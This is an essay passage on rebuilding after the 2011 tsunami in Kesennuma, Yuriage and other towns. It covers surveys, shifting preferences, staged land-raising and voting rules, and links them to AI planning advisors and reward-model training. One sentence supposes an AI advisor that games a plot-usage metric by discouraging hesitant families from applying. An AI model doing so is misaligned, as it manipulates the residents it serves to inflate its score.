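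The city had also held several larger meetings about its plans for the area in 2012, including two with about 100 people each. In March 2016, before construction, the Forestry Agency delivered notices of a meeting to 391 households, and about ten people came, according to its record of the Ozaki works. The low turnout could mean that most households were satisfied, or that they saw no point in discussing a wall whose height had been fixed three years earlier.

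The fishers had a say over a road across the wall to the harbour. In June 2017, seven members of the fishing cooperative asked for it to be 6 m wide instead of 4 m, and in August eight members accepted 4 m. It was sensible to ask them about the road, but by then nobody was asking them whether the harbour needed the wall.

The 518 m wall was finished by March 2021. The Forestry Agency's record puts its cost at ¥3.51 billion, and the agency's summary of the completed project puts it at ¥3.68 billion. Either figure is more than ten times what rebuilding the wall in Naiwan would have cost. The comparison is not entirely fair to the governor, because Ozaki's wall was part of a national rebuilding programme, while the prefecture would have had to pay for its own mistake in Naiwan. Yet the taxpayers he invoked in Naiwan had just as much reason to ask what they were getting for their money at Ozaki.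 At Ōya, where far more people signed a petition, the wall was moved. How many people counted as the community seems to have depended partly on how many made themselves heard.

### One survey and three majorities

An invented survey about a wall like Naiwan's shows how much it can matter who is counted. In it, 10,000 people across the prefecture each choose one remedy. Of these, 1,000 live in the district, including 50 rights-holders behind the wall. Each row of the table includes the people in the row above it.

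| Population counted | Rebuild the wall | Raise the land | Leave it as built | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-holders | 14 | **30** | 6 | 50 |
| Whole district | **600** | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All respondents in the prefecture | 2,500 | 1,500 | **6,000** | 10,000 |

Sixty percent of rights-holders want to raise the land, 60 percent of the district wants to rebuild the wall, and 60 percent of all respondents want to leave it alone. All three figures come from the same answers, counted correctly, so a news report could truthfully say that any of the three remedies has 60 percent support.

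The result in the last row also depends on whether the analyst corrects for where respondents live. One respondent in ten lives in the district, far more than the district's share of the prefecture's population of over two million. Correcting for this would move the result towards the answers of the 9,000 respondents who live elsewhere, 64 percent of whom want to leave the wall as it is. The correction is standard practice for estimating what the prefecture thinks, but using it to decide what to do about the wall would reduce the influence of the people who have to look at it.

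Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes still requires deciding how much each stake counts. If each rights-holder's answer counts 100 times, each other district resident's 10 times, and everyone else's once, rebuilding comes first with 39 percent, ahead of leaving the wall with 35 percent. With weights of 20, 5 and 1, leaving the wall comes first with 47 percent. Both sets of weights give the most say to the people nearest the wall, and we could not determine which set is correct by measuring the water or the view.

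### What an advisor should report

If an AI planning advisor had told the governor that 60 percent wanted to leave the wall as built, or told the council that 60 percent wanted to rebuild, it would have accepted its listener's view of who the community was. An advisor can do this without being told to take a side. For example, a language model that summarises a file of public comments treats the people who wrote in as the community unless someone tells it otherwise.

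The advisor should instead give the result for each population that a party to the dispute has a serious reason to cite. For the invented survey, the report would contain all three rows. It should also say why it counts each group. For example, rights-holders would live with the new steps between plots, and taxpayers would pay part of the cost. Four or five populations will usually be enough. A list of twenty would let each side pick a favourable row, and officials might stop reading.

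If rights-holders, the district and the prefecture all wanted the plots handed over without delay, the advisor could say so plainly without anyone having to solve the boundary problem first. Such agreement is worth looking for, because people who disagree about who should decide may still want some of the same things.

If the populations disagree, the commissioner has to choose which one to follow and defend the choice. It should choose before the answers arrive, while nobody knows which population would favour which remedy. The city and the prefecture agreed with the council's chair to ask the rights-holders, but they seem not to have settled what the answers would decide. An advisor could ask for a written decision on this before it sends out a questionnaire. If the commissioner later changes the population, the report should record when and keep the original result beside the new one.

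Any earlier agreement also belongs in the report, above the percentages. For Naiwan, that would have been the prefecture's March 2017 agreement with the council to lower the wall by 22 cm. A reader would then have understood that the survey was about whether to release the prefecture from a commitment. The governor might still have left the wall as it was, but he would have had to explain why the commitment no longer held.

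Some people belong in none of the rows. A survey based on current addresses in the district would miss households displaced from Kesennuma, even if they hoped to return. It would also miss people not yet born, and it may miss residents who seldom answer surveys. The advisor can't answer for these people, but it can list them as uncounted, with an estimate of their number where one exists. A commissioner could then try to reach the displaced households before calling any result the community's opinion.

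## Preferences that change while rebuilding drags on

Even a survey that reaches everyone with a stake in a place records only what they want on the day they answer. Minami Kesennuma, a low-lying district between the bay and a river, had about 1,560 households before the tsunami. The city raised the ground by about 3 m and finished in September 2019, about two and a half years late. By the end of 2020 only 501 households had settled there, 344 of them in public housing, according to *Kesennuma 10 Years after the Tsunami*, an account by a local journalist who became a civic leader. Some families distrusted the site even after the city raised it, and the long wait discouraged others.

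An advisor could plan for what those families said they wanted in 2012, for what they did in 2019, or for what they would have wanted with better information.

### Four kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says when asked, for example by ticking "a plot on raised land" on a city questionnaire. A revealed preference is what a person shows by choosing. If a household that ticked that box later buys a house inland, it reveals a preference for that house over the plot. Economists often trust choices more than answers because people have to give something up when they choose. But a choice shows only how a person ranks the options open at that moment. The household may have bought the house only because the plot would not be ready for six years.

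An informed preference is what a person would want if they understood the relevant facts well, such as how deep a Level 2 tsunami would be on the raised plot. At a 2023 discussion in the port district of Yuriage, one participant recalled that people in their seventies and eighties had not understood the terms "land readjustment" and "collective relocation". Anyone who chose between the two on a form without understanding them was hardly stating an informed preference.

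An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what a person can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated the idea with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished adaptive preferences from learned ones. Someone who has tried both options and prefers one will probably go on preferring it, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the lost option returns.

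The economist Amartya Sen worried that self-reported contentment can be a poor measure of welfare, because people who have been poor for a long time may learn to want little. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water but did not protest until a government programme showed them that they could expect better.

Kesennuma, which finished its public housing in 2017 and its last relocation estate in 2019, may be an example. By then households had aged and shrunk, and many that had signed up for their own house switched to public housing. An elderly couple who now say a small flat suits them may have learned that a house is too much work or may have given up hope of one, and they would tick the same box on a form either way.

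### The case against overriding what people say

Revealed preferences are the best evidence of demand, but they come too late to plan with, since nobody can move onto raised land until the city has raised it. An advisor therefore has to start from what people say they want. It is harder to decide whether the advisor may set those answers aside when they seem uninformed or shaped by limited options.

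Sen and Nussbaum give a good reason not to treat contentment as proof that people are doing well. Nussbaum argued that governments should secure certain basic capabilities, including bodily health, whether or not people ask for them. A resident who has stopped complaining about a damp temporary home still has a claim to a dry one. But these capabilities are only a minimum, and a city can't use them to decide whether a family should live by the harbour or inland.

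Suppose a man of 80 wants to rebuild near the harbour, and an advisor concludes that he would choose an inland flat if he understood the risk and the cost. The conclusion may be correct, but the advisor has replaced his answer with a guess. He can't correct the guess by repeating himself, because the advisor would discount his next answer for the same reason. The guess also suits a city that would rather not pay to raise his plot.

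Adapting can also be sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that people often have good reason to act on adapted preferences that they would endorse on reflection. Someone who comes to like a new neighbourhood after losing the old one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

An advisor that suspects a preference is uninformed should therefore supply the information and ask again. If it suspects adaptation, it can use Elster's contrast as a rough test. It would find out whether the city could still offer the lost option and, if so, put that option back on the form. In both cases, the advisor should still count the person's answer.

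Researchers disagree in a similar way about AI assistants in general. Many training methods aim to satisfy a user's preferences and assume that these stay fixed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against both this aim and this assumption. If a preference changes because someone has learned something, an AI system can aim to satisfy the informed preference. If it changes through drift, deliberate changes in values, or adaptation to oppressive conditions, the later preference isn't better informed, and the preferences alone don't determine which one the system should serve.

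Another danger of serving whatever a person wants now is that the system may shift people's preferences in undesirable ways. For instance, if a city judged a planning advisor by the share of raised plots in use, the advisor could score well by discouraging hesitant families from applying.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding an assistant to the standards of its role instead. A good assistant admits it may not know what someone wants, helps with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and lets people's values change without manipulating them. They leave the exact standards for society to decide and acknowledge that it is not obvious which influences on a person's values are legitimate.

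This is good guidance for talking with one household, but a city also has to decide how many plots to raise. For that it needs to forecast how many households will build, and it can fairly predict that some won't do what they say. The advisor should report this forecast separately from what households say they want. Writing "Eighty households want a plot, and we expect 55 to build" respects all 80 answers, whereas "55 households want a plot" replaces them with the forecast.

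### Intention surveys and smaller plans

After 2011, cities based the size of their plans mainly on intention surveys, in which households said where and how they hoped to rebuild. Many households were undecided at first, and others changed their minds or moved to another town. The Reconstruction Agency's *東日本大震災からの復興政策 10年間の振り返り* (2023), a draft of its ten-year review, reports that cities cut the planned population of land readjustment projects by about 15 percent between the first planning decision and the last revision. In relocation projects that a public developer carried out for local governments, a final check before the main earthworks reduced the number of plots by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

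These cuts show that asking again worked, because the cities learned of the change before they built the plots. It worked better for relocation estates, which need plots only for the households that sign up. *Maladaptation, fragmentation, and other secondary effects of centralized post-disaster urban planning* (Kondo and Lizarralde, 2021) points out that land readjustment gives owners a new plot whether or not they mean to build on it. A city may therefore have to provide the land even when it knows that demand has fallen.

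### Yuriage

Yuriage, in the city of Natori, had 7,103 residents before the tsunami, which killed 753 people there. It was an old port with a well-known morning market and a suburb of Sendai, the region's largest city. Residents disagreed about whether to rebuild on raised land or move inland. Tsuji, Uchida and colleagues (2024) trace the dispute in *閖上復興まちづくりの「これまで」と「これから」* and record a discussion with residents who took part in it.

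On 7 August 2011, less than five months after the disaster, the local members of a city advisory council voted five to three for rebuilding in place. The city adopted this policy without explaining to the groups that had proposed moving inland why it had left out their plans. In April 2012, about 314 people came to a public meeting, where some asked to move inland of the expressway and some questioned rebuilding on the original site. The mayor, who supported rebuilding in place, won re-election that July by 15,616 votes to 6,381, though the whole city voted, not only Yuriage.

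That summer the city interviewed households individually. In February 2013 the mayor announced that collective relocation would be available for part of the project area, and the city cut the area of land it would raise from 70 hectares to 45. After another round of interviews in April, it cut that area again, to 32 hectares, and planned about 100 public homes inland. In October, a petition for an early start had 1,721 signatures, and another for relocation sites and public housing outside the project area had 455.

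Construction began in late 2014, about two years later than at the relocation site in Iwanuma. The plan had shrunk by more than half, but this doesn't prove that many people had changed their minds. Some had wanted to move inland from the start, but the vote of eight people didn't show how many. The city may have taken two years to discover a disagreement that a proper survey could have found in the first autumn.

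A community council founded in May 2014 made faster progress. Its members visited temporary housing to talk with people who planned to return, and the city adopted many of its proposals for streets, shops and public housing. One member thought it succeeded partly because people had calmed down by then and already knew the main arguments. The council also had an easier task, since it spoke mainly for those who still intended to live in Yuriage.

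The new town opened in May 2019 and had 3,169 residents in August 2023, fewer than half as many as before. Many are young newcomers. At the discussion, one man called the rebuilding a great success, while another said that only about five of his 40 to 50 former classmates lived there. In a 2021 survey, people in Natori reported more recovery in their lives than people elsewhere in Miyagi and Iwate did. But the Natori figures cover current residents, including some who arrived after the tsunami, so they can't show whether the plan suited the people who left.

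### Raised land without houses

MLIT publishes how much of the building land from readjustment projects is in use. These are its figures for the end of December 2023:

| District | Building land (ha) | In use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yuriage, Natori | 32.7 | 97 |
| Naiwan, Kesennuma | 6.4 | 88 |
| Central Onagawa | 89.9 | 76 |
| Minami Kesennuma | 21.7 | 69 |
| Takata, Rikuzentakata | 85.4 | 41 |
| Imaizumi, Rikuzentakata | 32.7 | 35 |
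| All 65 districts | 1,009 | 74 |

The land is filling slowly. In the 50 mainly residential districts, 68 percent of the finished land was in use at the end of 2020, according to MLIT, and 73 percent three years later. These figures count farming and car parks as use, so the share of land with buildings on it is lower.

Yuriage's figure is high partly because its plan was cut repeatedly and partly because it is near Sendai. A remote town could have cut its plan just as carefully and still have empty plots.

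In Takata, the centre of Rikuzentakata, the city first planned to raise the land under the old town. When it surveyed residents, only 14.3 percent of survivors wanted to rebuild where they had lived, while 53 percent preferred to move together to another site within the district. The city added six relocation sites but still went ahead with the largest land-raising project in the region, about 82 hectares. When it later asked landowners there, more than 60 percent had no plans to build a house or open a business. Much of this mismatch was already visible in the first survey, so acting on those answers would have helped more than asking more often.

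Some owners never intended to build. Local governments told the Reconstruction Agency that some survivors wanted to keep land that had belonged to their ancestors and hoped their descendants would use it. For these owners, an empty plot fulfils a preference, although the public paid to prepare it. Kondo and Lizarralde put the cost of developing one plot, on raised land or a relocation estate, at more than US$600,000.

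### Changed minds and long waits

Households can disappear from a plan for different reasons, and the number of empty plots doesn't distinguish between them:

| Why the household is missing | What changed | Would faster building have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| It learned more about the risk or cost and chose another place | Its preference | Probably not |
| Someone died, the children left or income fell | Its circumstances | Sometimes |
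| It wanted to return but needed a home sooner | Only the length of the wait | Yes |
| It wanted to keep the land without building | Nothing | No |

In Ogatsu, a group of fishing villages in the city of Ishinomaki, most affected households told the city in 2012 that they wanted to live close to their old homes. Sixteen new settlements were built near the harbours, with views of the sea. But Yamanaka, Sato and Fujimoto (2018) report in *Reconstruction Area Opinions of Affected Households and Locations of New Towns* that the number of householders hoping to return fell by 48 percent between 2011 and 2017. Many of those who did return were elderly and worked in fishing.

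The number fell most where the damage was heavy or the new settlement took too long. The link with delay suggests many people could not wait. But badly damaged villages may also have taken longest to rebuild, and their residents had other reasons to leave, such as the loss of neighbours. To separate these causes, someone would have to ask the households that left whether they would have taken a plot if it had been ready.

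Kondo and Lizarralde come close to this with two surveys, from 2014 and 2016, of households in nine municipalities that had moved inland or uphill on their own. Most wanted to reduce their risk from tsunamis. They avoided the raised land partly because they could build faster elsewhere and partly because they feared it would flood again, and many families may have had both reasons. These households were generally satisfied to have rebuilt quickly but worried about money and isolation. In Rikuzentakata, some of the new houses stand in areas prone to landslides.

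Small yearly losses add up. In a hypothetical city where 100 households sign up for plots and 8 percent of those remaining withdraw each year, about 61 (100 × 0.92⁶) would be left after six years. If the city had built all 100 plots, it would have about 39 too many. Ogatsu's loss was faster, at about 10 percent a year if the rate was constant.

In the invented town, finishing in three years would keep about 78 households. If half of the households that withdraw leave only because they can't bear the wait, the city could instead make the wait easier, for instance by providing better temporary homes near the old district. That might halve the yearly loss to 4 percent, and about 78 households would also remain after six years. An advisor that recorded every withdrawal as a change of mind would never suggest this.

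### The return to the shore

Over a much longer period, preferences can also shift back towards living by the sea. In *Transition of Housing Location in the Damaged Coastal Areas*, Murao and Isoyama studied 53 coastal districts in Iwate that tsunamis struck in 1896 and 1933. After 1896, nine rebuilt in place, ten moved to higher ground and stayed there, and eleven moved but came back. Murao and Isoyama could not classify the rest. People returned because the new sites were far from the boats, lacked drinking water or were hard to reach.

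Returning to the shore was dangerous. Of eight districts that had moved to higher ground and stayed there, seven lost a much smaller share of their buildings in 1933 than in 1896. Six of the districts that had rebuilt on the shore or returned to it again lost more than 60 percent of their buildings.

After 1933 the government moved most of the 53 districts uphill. Murao and Isoyama used aerial photographs to count the houses later built on the low ground in seven of the districts. Taro, one of the seven, had chosen to stay behind a seawall. In the other six, the number of houses in the danger area rose from 120 in 1948 to 355 in 1977 and 497 in 2010.

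They also interviewed 100 households in the seven districts in December 2010 and January 2011, weeks before the next great tsunami. Most had inherited their land. Some had grown up on the higher ground where their parents had moved, and moved down to family land on the coast when they married. Of 27 people from outside who had chosen the coast, 19 had known of the danger, and 11 of those had considered the seawalls. Some said they would not have come without the walls.

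Much of this was not a change of mind, because the people who moved down had never decided to move up. Their parents, who remembered the wave, had made that decision, but the children lived with the inconvenience of the higher ground every day. A relocation plan that relies on survivors' fear will weaken as the survivors die, so it also needs to provide water, transport and a usable route to the harbour. Giving a say to the people who will inherit the site is a separate problem.

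### Building in stages

If demand is uncertain, a city can build part of a plan and decide on the rest later. In another invented example, a town may need 100 raised plots. Raising a plot costs 1 unit now and 1.3 later, because the contractors have to come back. Sixty households are certain to build. Either all of the other 40 plots will be wanted or none will.

Raising every plot now costs 100. Raising 60 plots first costs 60, plus another 52 (40 × 1.3) if the remaining 40 turn out to be wanted. If *p* is the chance that they are wanted, the expected cost is 60 + 52*p*, which is less than 100 whenever *p* is below 40/52, or about 77 percent. At even odds, the town would expect to pay 86 instead of 100. Building in stages can therefore be cheaper even when the later plots will probably be wanted.

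This leaves out how waiting harms the 40 households. If the delay harms each of them as much as spending another 0.3 units would, the threshold falls to 62.5 percent. The chance *p* also depends on the decision. A family that hears it must wait for the second stage may leave, and the plot the town saved money on will then seem unnecessary. An advisor should estimate how many people a delay would drive away and count them as a loss.

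Each stage should also cover a whole block or street, because a city can't easily raise one plot by 3 m and leave the next at the old level. In Minami Kesennuma, some people had already repaired their homes when the project reached them, and workers had to demolish those houses to raise the land. The city should therefore tell people early which stage they are in.

Kondo and Lizarralde conclude that uncertain recoveries call for incremental action. The Reconstruction Agency reports that some cities did this by building in phases, putting a community hall and a library in one building, or replacing a planned sewer network with separate treatment tanks. With tanks, a town can revise its plans by adding more as houses appear, whereas a sewer sized for 100 homes still needs upkeep if only 60 use it. Raised land is much harder to undo. The first stage should go to households that are ready to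 commit, and the second should start only when enough others are.

### Dating the answers and asking again

An AI planning advisor should store each preference with its date and what the person knew at the time. An invented entry might read: "March 2013: wants a plot on raised land if the school reopens; was told plots would be ready in 2016; no answer since." If the city postpones the plots to 2018, the advisor can find everyone who relied on the old date. It should treat their answers as outdated, even those given only a month earlier.

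The condition about the school matters because households wait to see what other households and the city will do. In its summary of lessons, the Reconstruction Agency lists unsettled plans among the reasons intentions changed. People can't say firmly whether they will return to a district until they know what will be there. An advisor could ask what each household would do if the school reopened, or if half of its neighbours came back, and use the answers to find a plan that enough people would join.

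Interviews should supplement the forms because relatives often disagree and a household form records only one answer. A wife may want to live inland near her daughter while her husband wants to stay near his boat. The Reconstruction Agency recommends asking individuals, households and whole settlements, and repeating the questions as plans develop. Aggregation rules determine how to combine the answers into one plan.

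But being asked repeatedly is tiring. Between January and April 2014, Natori sent out three overlapping questionnaires about land sales, relocation plots and public housing, and sought individual interviews with about 1,400 households. Response rates ranged from 87 to 96 percent, but people could hardly stop answering when their homes depended on it. At the Yuriage discussion, residents complained more about their own questions going unanswered. Officials would promise to look into a question but come to the next meeting without an answer, so someone would ask it again.

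AI could make this worse, because it makes surveys easy for the city to run while each household still has to reopen a painful decision. The advisor should ask only when the answer can still change an upcoming decision. It should show people what they said last time, let them confirm it within a minute, and tell them afterwards what the city did with it. Households should also be able to change their answers between surveys.

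If a household doesn't reply, the advisor should keep its last answer, mark it as old and lower the forecast if experience justifies it. It shouldn't record that the household has withdrawn. Before the city gives up the household's plot, someone should call or visit, because families who had to move far away are the hardest to reach and the most likely to have missed the letter.

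## Turning conflicting rankings into one recommendation

Households' answers may conflict even when they are all up to date, and the town still has to pick one plan. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's rankings into one choice or ranking. An advisor that recommends a plan "on the basis of the survey" has used such a rule, even if its report doesn't mention one.

A hypothetical bay has 100 households and three options: a high wall on the old site (W), a low wall with raised land behind it (L), and relocation uphill without a wall (R).

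| Households | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 older householders | W | L | R |
| 35 fishing families | L | R | W |
| 25 families with small children | R | W | L |

The older householders want to live where they always have, behind the highest wall possible. The fishing families need to see their boats and reach them easily. The families with small children want to live above the water, and if they have to stay on the shore, they want the high wall.

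### A majority against every plan

Suppose the households compare the plans two at a time. W beats L by 65 to 35, L beats R by 75 to 25, and R beats W by 60 to 40. Whichever plan the advisor recommends, a majority would prefer another. This can happen even though each household's ranking is consistent, because a different majority forms on each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

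The town could vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, but the order of the votes would decide the result:

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| W or L | W, 65 to 35 | W or R | R, 60 to 40 |
| L or R | L, 75 to 25 | L or W | W, 65 to 35 |
| R or W | R, 60 to 40 | R or L | L, 75 to 25 |

The plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can make any of the three win. A town can also influence the result without meaning to. If people in this bay first chose the type of wall and then voted on whether to move uphill instead, they would end up moving uphill.

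The numbers in this example were chosen to produce a cycle, which seldom happens in elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports that one candidate beat every other head to head in 99.6 percent of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish ones, and 73.6 percent of 22,309 online polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) gives 86 percent for its whole collection but only 37 percent for rankings of cities. Rebuilding plans differ in safety, cost, location and appearance, so rankings of them may resemble rankings of cities more than rankings of candidates.

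More options also mean more chances for a cycle. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if people ranked options at random, a cycle somewhere among them would become almost certain as the number of options grew. Real rankings aren't random, but an AI advisor that drafts fifty variants of a plan could still create conflicts that three plans would not.

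### First choices and points

If each household votes only for its favourite, W wins with 40 votes. W also wins an instant runoff, which drops R, the plan with the fewest first choices, and passes its 25 votes to those households' second choices. But neither count shows that 60 households prefer R to W.

The Borda count, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a plan 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. W gets 105 points (40 × 2 + 25), L gets 110 (35 × 2 + 40) and R gets 85 (25 × 2 + 35). L wins because only 25 households rank it last, even though 65 prefer the high wall to L.

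Removing R, the option with the fewest points, reverses this result. If geologists find that the uphill site is prone to landslides, the town has to choose between W and L, and W wins by 65 to 35.

Listing a plan twice can matter just as much. Suppose the form offers the high wall in bare concrete and with a planted slope, and every household ranks the planted version immediately above the bare one. If the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the planted wall gets 205, L and R get 145 each, and the bare wall gets 105. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) warn in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the Borda count handles such near-duplicates badly. An advisor that drafts the options can therefore change the winner without altering anyone's answers.

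Households can also gain by misreporting what they want. If ten of the older householders pretend to like L least, L falls to 100 points and R rises to 95, so W wins with 105. But if all forty do it, R wins with 125 points, and they get the plan they really like least. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was for honest people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). Conitzer and colleagues point out that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote.

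### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid all of these difficulties. His theorem covers any procedure that takes a ranking of the options from each member of a finite group and produces a ranking for the group. If there are more than two options, no such procedure meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties |
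| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If each person ranks two options against each other the same way in two sets of rankings, the group does too |

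Pairwise majority voting fails social ordering in the bay because it produces a cycle. The Borda count fails independence. When ten older householders moved L below R, no household changed its ranking of W against L, but the group's ranking of those two plans reversed. Independence compares two sets of rankings of the same options, so removing R from the list is not strictly a failure of independence, although it looks like one and Arrow himself used the example of a candidate who dies after the vote. Letting a single household decide would meet every condition except non-dictatorship.

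*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as formally a generalisation of Condorcet's cycle. The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every set of rankings people might have, so it doesn't show that every vote is arbitrary. If one plan in the bay beat each of the others head-to-head, majority voting would give a clear answer.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a group has to relax independence if it wants to avoid dictators and vetoes. This seems reasonable, because a household that ranks L below both other plans probably minds it more than one that ranks it second, and a rule that meets independence can't use that information. But a rule that does use it also gives the ten dishonest householders an opportunity to influence the result by misreporting their rankings.

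### A vote on height alone

The bay would have no cycle if the only question were the height of the wall. Suppose the fishing families want a 4 m wall, the families with small children want 7 m and the older householders want 10 m, and each household likes a height less the further it is above or below its favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. A 7 m wall then beats a 4 m wall by 65 to 35 and a 10 m wall by 60 to 40, and no other height can beat it.

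Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a ranking. The median voter's favourite ranks first, with as many people wanting more as wanting less. With 100 households, two are in the middle, but here both want a 7 m wall. If they differed, the town could add one fixed extra vote to break the tie. The median is also hard to manipulate. If every fishing family claimed to want no wall, the median would still be 7 m.

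W, L and R differ in where people would live as well as in height. The households' preferences are single-peaked only if the plans can be placed on a line so that each household likes plans less the further they are from its favourite. Then nobody could rank the middle of the three plans last. But 40 households put R last, 35 put W last and 25 put L last, so no plan can go in the middle. In *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Morreau (2014) makes the same observation about Condorcet's original example.

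The town could vote on height, location and housing separately, but the answers depend on one another. A household that would accept a 4 m wall in front of raised land might want 10 m if the land stayed low. Discussion is sometimes more useful than separate votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that it can bring preferences closer to single-peaked. If residents came to see the choice as mainly about safety, they could still disagree about how much safety they wanted, but the median resident's preference would be a natural compromise.

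### Training on comparisons

An AI advisor may also have picked up an aggregation rule in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Each answer gets only one score, so where people disagree, the score has to combine their opinions.

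Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this method ranks options in the same order as the Borda count. They assumed unlimited comparisons, evenly drawn pairs and a model free to give each option any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Options with higher scores always have higher predicted win rates, so the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons gets the highest score.

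If the bay's households supplied the comparisons, L would get the highest score, followed by W and R. A single scale can't represent a cycle, so the scores would predict that about 52 percent of households prefer L to W, when only 35 percent do.

Small technical steps can change the rule for combining rankings. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers treat a split opinion as noise and keep only the majority's answer for each pair. The scores then rank options by how many pairwise contests they win, so the bay's three plans would tie with one win each.

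Reward models also use one formula for all answers, so they can score an answer that everyone preferred below the alternative. That violates weak Pareto, perhaps the mildest of Arrow's conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) measures how much leeway such a formula needs to meet conditions of this kind.

An advisor trained this way would not necessarily recommend L, since the people who compared chatbot answers were not the bay's residents. But the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. Such a tendency would fit the calls for balance that Deng and colleagues found in their planning test, though the test didn't establish what caused them.

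Conitzer and colleagues want developers to have several people rank the same answers, then combine the rankings before training with an explicitly chosen rule. They don't recommend a particular rule, and they give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules each put a different option first.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In the bay, that mixture would be W 50 percent of the time, R 30 percent and L 20 percent. A chatbot can vary its answers like this across thousands of conversations, but a planning advisor that did the same would recommend the high wall to one neighbour and relocation to the next, when the town can carry out only one plan.

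### How much people stand to lose

Rankings don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so after training on users' comparisons of its answers, the chatbot mentions the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

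Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit a method can lose in this way. They divide the highest average benefit any choice could bring by the average benefit of the method's choice, and call the largest possible ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

The result depends on a number, β, that describes how reliably people pick the option that is better for them. At β = 5, someone for whom one option is ideal and the other worthless picks the ideal one 99.3 percent of the time. If each person then makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, or more than about 40 percent of the possible benefit. Nash learning reaches this limit. Gölz and colleagues could prove only that the Borda count keeps distortion below about 6.4. Standard training can do far worse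 when the model must also stay close to its earlier behaviour, as developers usually require.

These are worst cases. In the case that produces the limit of 2.5, a small minority has a great deal at stake, the majority cares only a little, and every comparison splits evenly. A few fishing families facing a large inland majority could be in a similar position.

The obvious remedy is to ask people how much each plan is worth to them. Suppose the households score the plans from 0 to 10, and everyone in a group gives the same scores:

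| | W | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 older householders | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 35 fishing families | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 families with small children | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Total for all households | 550 | 680 | 580 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The utilitarian rule picks the plan with the highest total, L. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi gave an influential argument for adding up utilities. He assumed that individuals and society both choose rationally under uncertainty, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. He proved that society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof doesn't determine the weights, so counting everyone equally requires a further argument.

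The worst-off rule picks the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is R. The philosopher John Rawls defended a related principle, though he meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for decisions about a single wall. The rule protects the fishing families from W, but it ignores how many people are badly off. It would still pick R if one household scored L at 2 and the other 99 scored it at 10, as long as nobody scored R below 3.

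Both rules need scores that mean the same thing for every household. A family that fishes for a living might give W a 0 because the wall would take away its livelihood, while neighbours who have retired from fishing might give the same score because the wall would hide the sea. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels does not avoid Arrow's impossibility unless one can also compare those strengths between people.

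Weighting groups' points differently can change which plan the advisor recommends. If the fishing families' points count half as much as everyone else's, plan W has the highest total. If the points of families with small children count double, plan R has the highest total.

But most people would accept that losing a livelihood is worse than losing a view, even if nobody can say how many times worse. If the other groups' points count equally, L keeps the highest total as long as a fishing family's point is worth at least 0.63 times as much as anyone else's. So someone who is sure that the fishing families have at least as much at stake as the others can accept L's lead without settling the exact ratio.

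### What the advisor can report

Language models already choose between such rules when nobody tells them which to use. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In the main cases, the option with the highest total rating was different from the one favored by the worst-off rule.

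When the request didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 percent of these cases. When the users kept that decision for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option. They explained which rule led to which option and asked the users to choose. All three models could apply either rule correctly, but they favoured different outcomes when left to choose.

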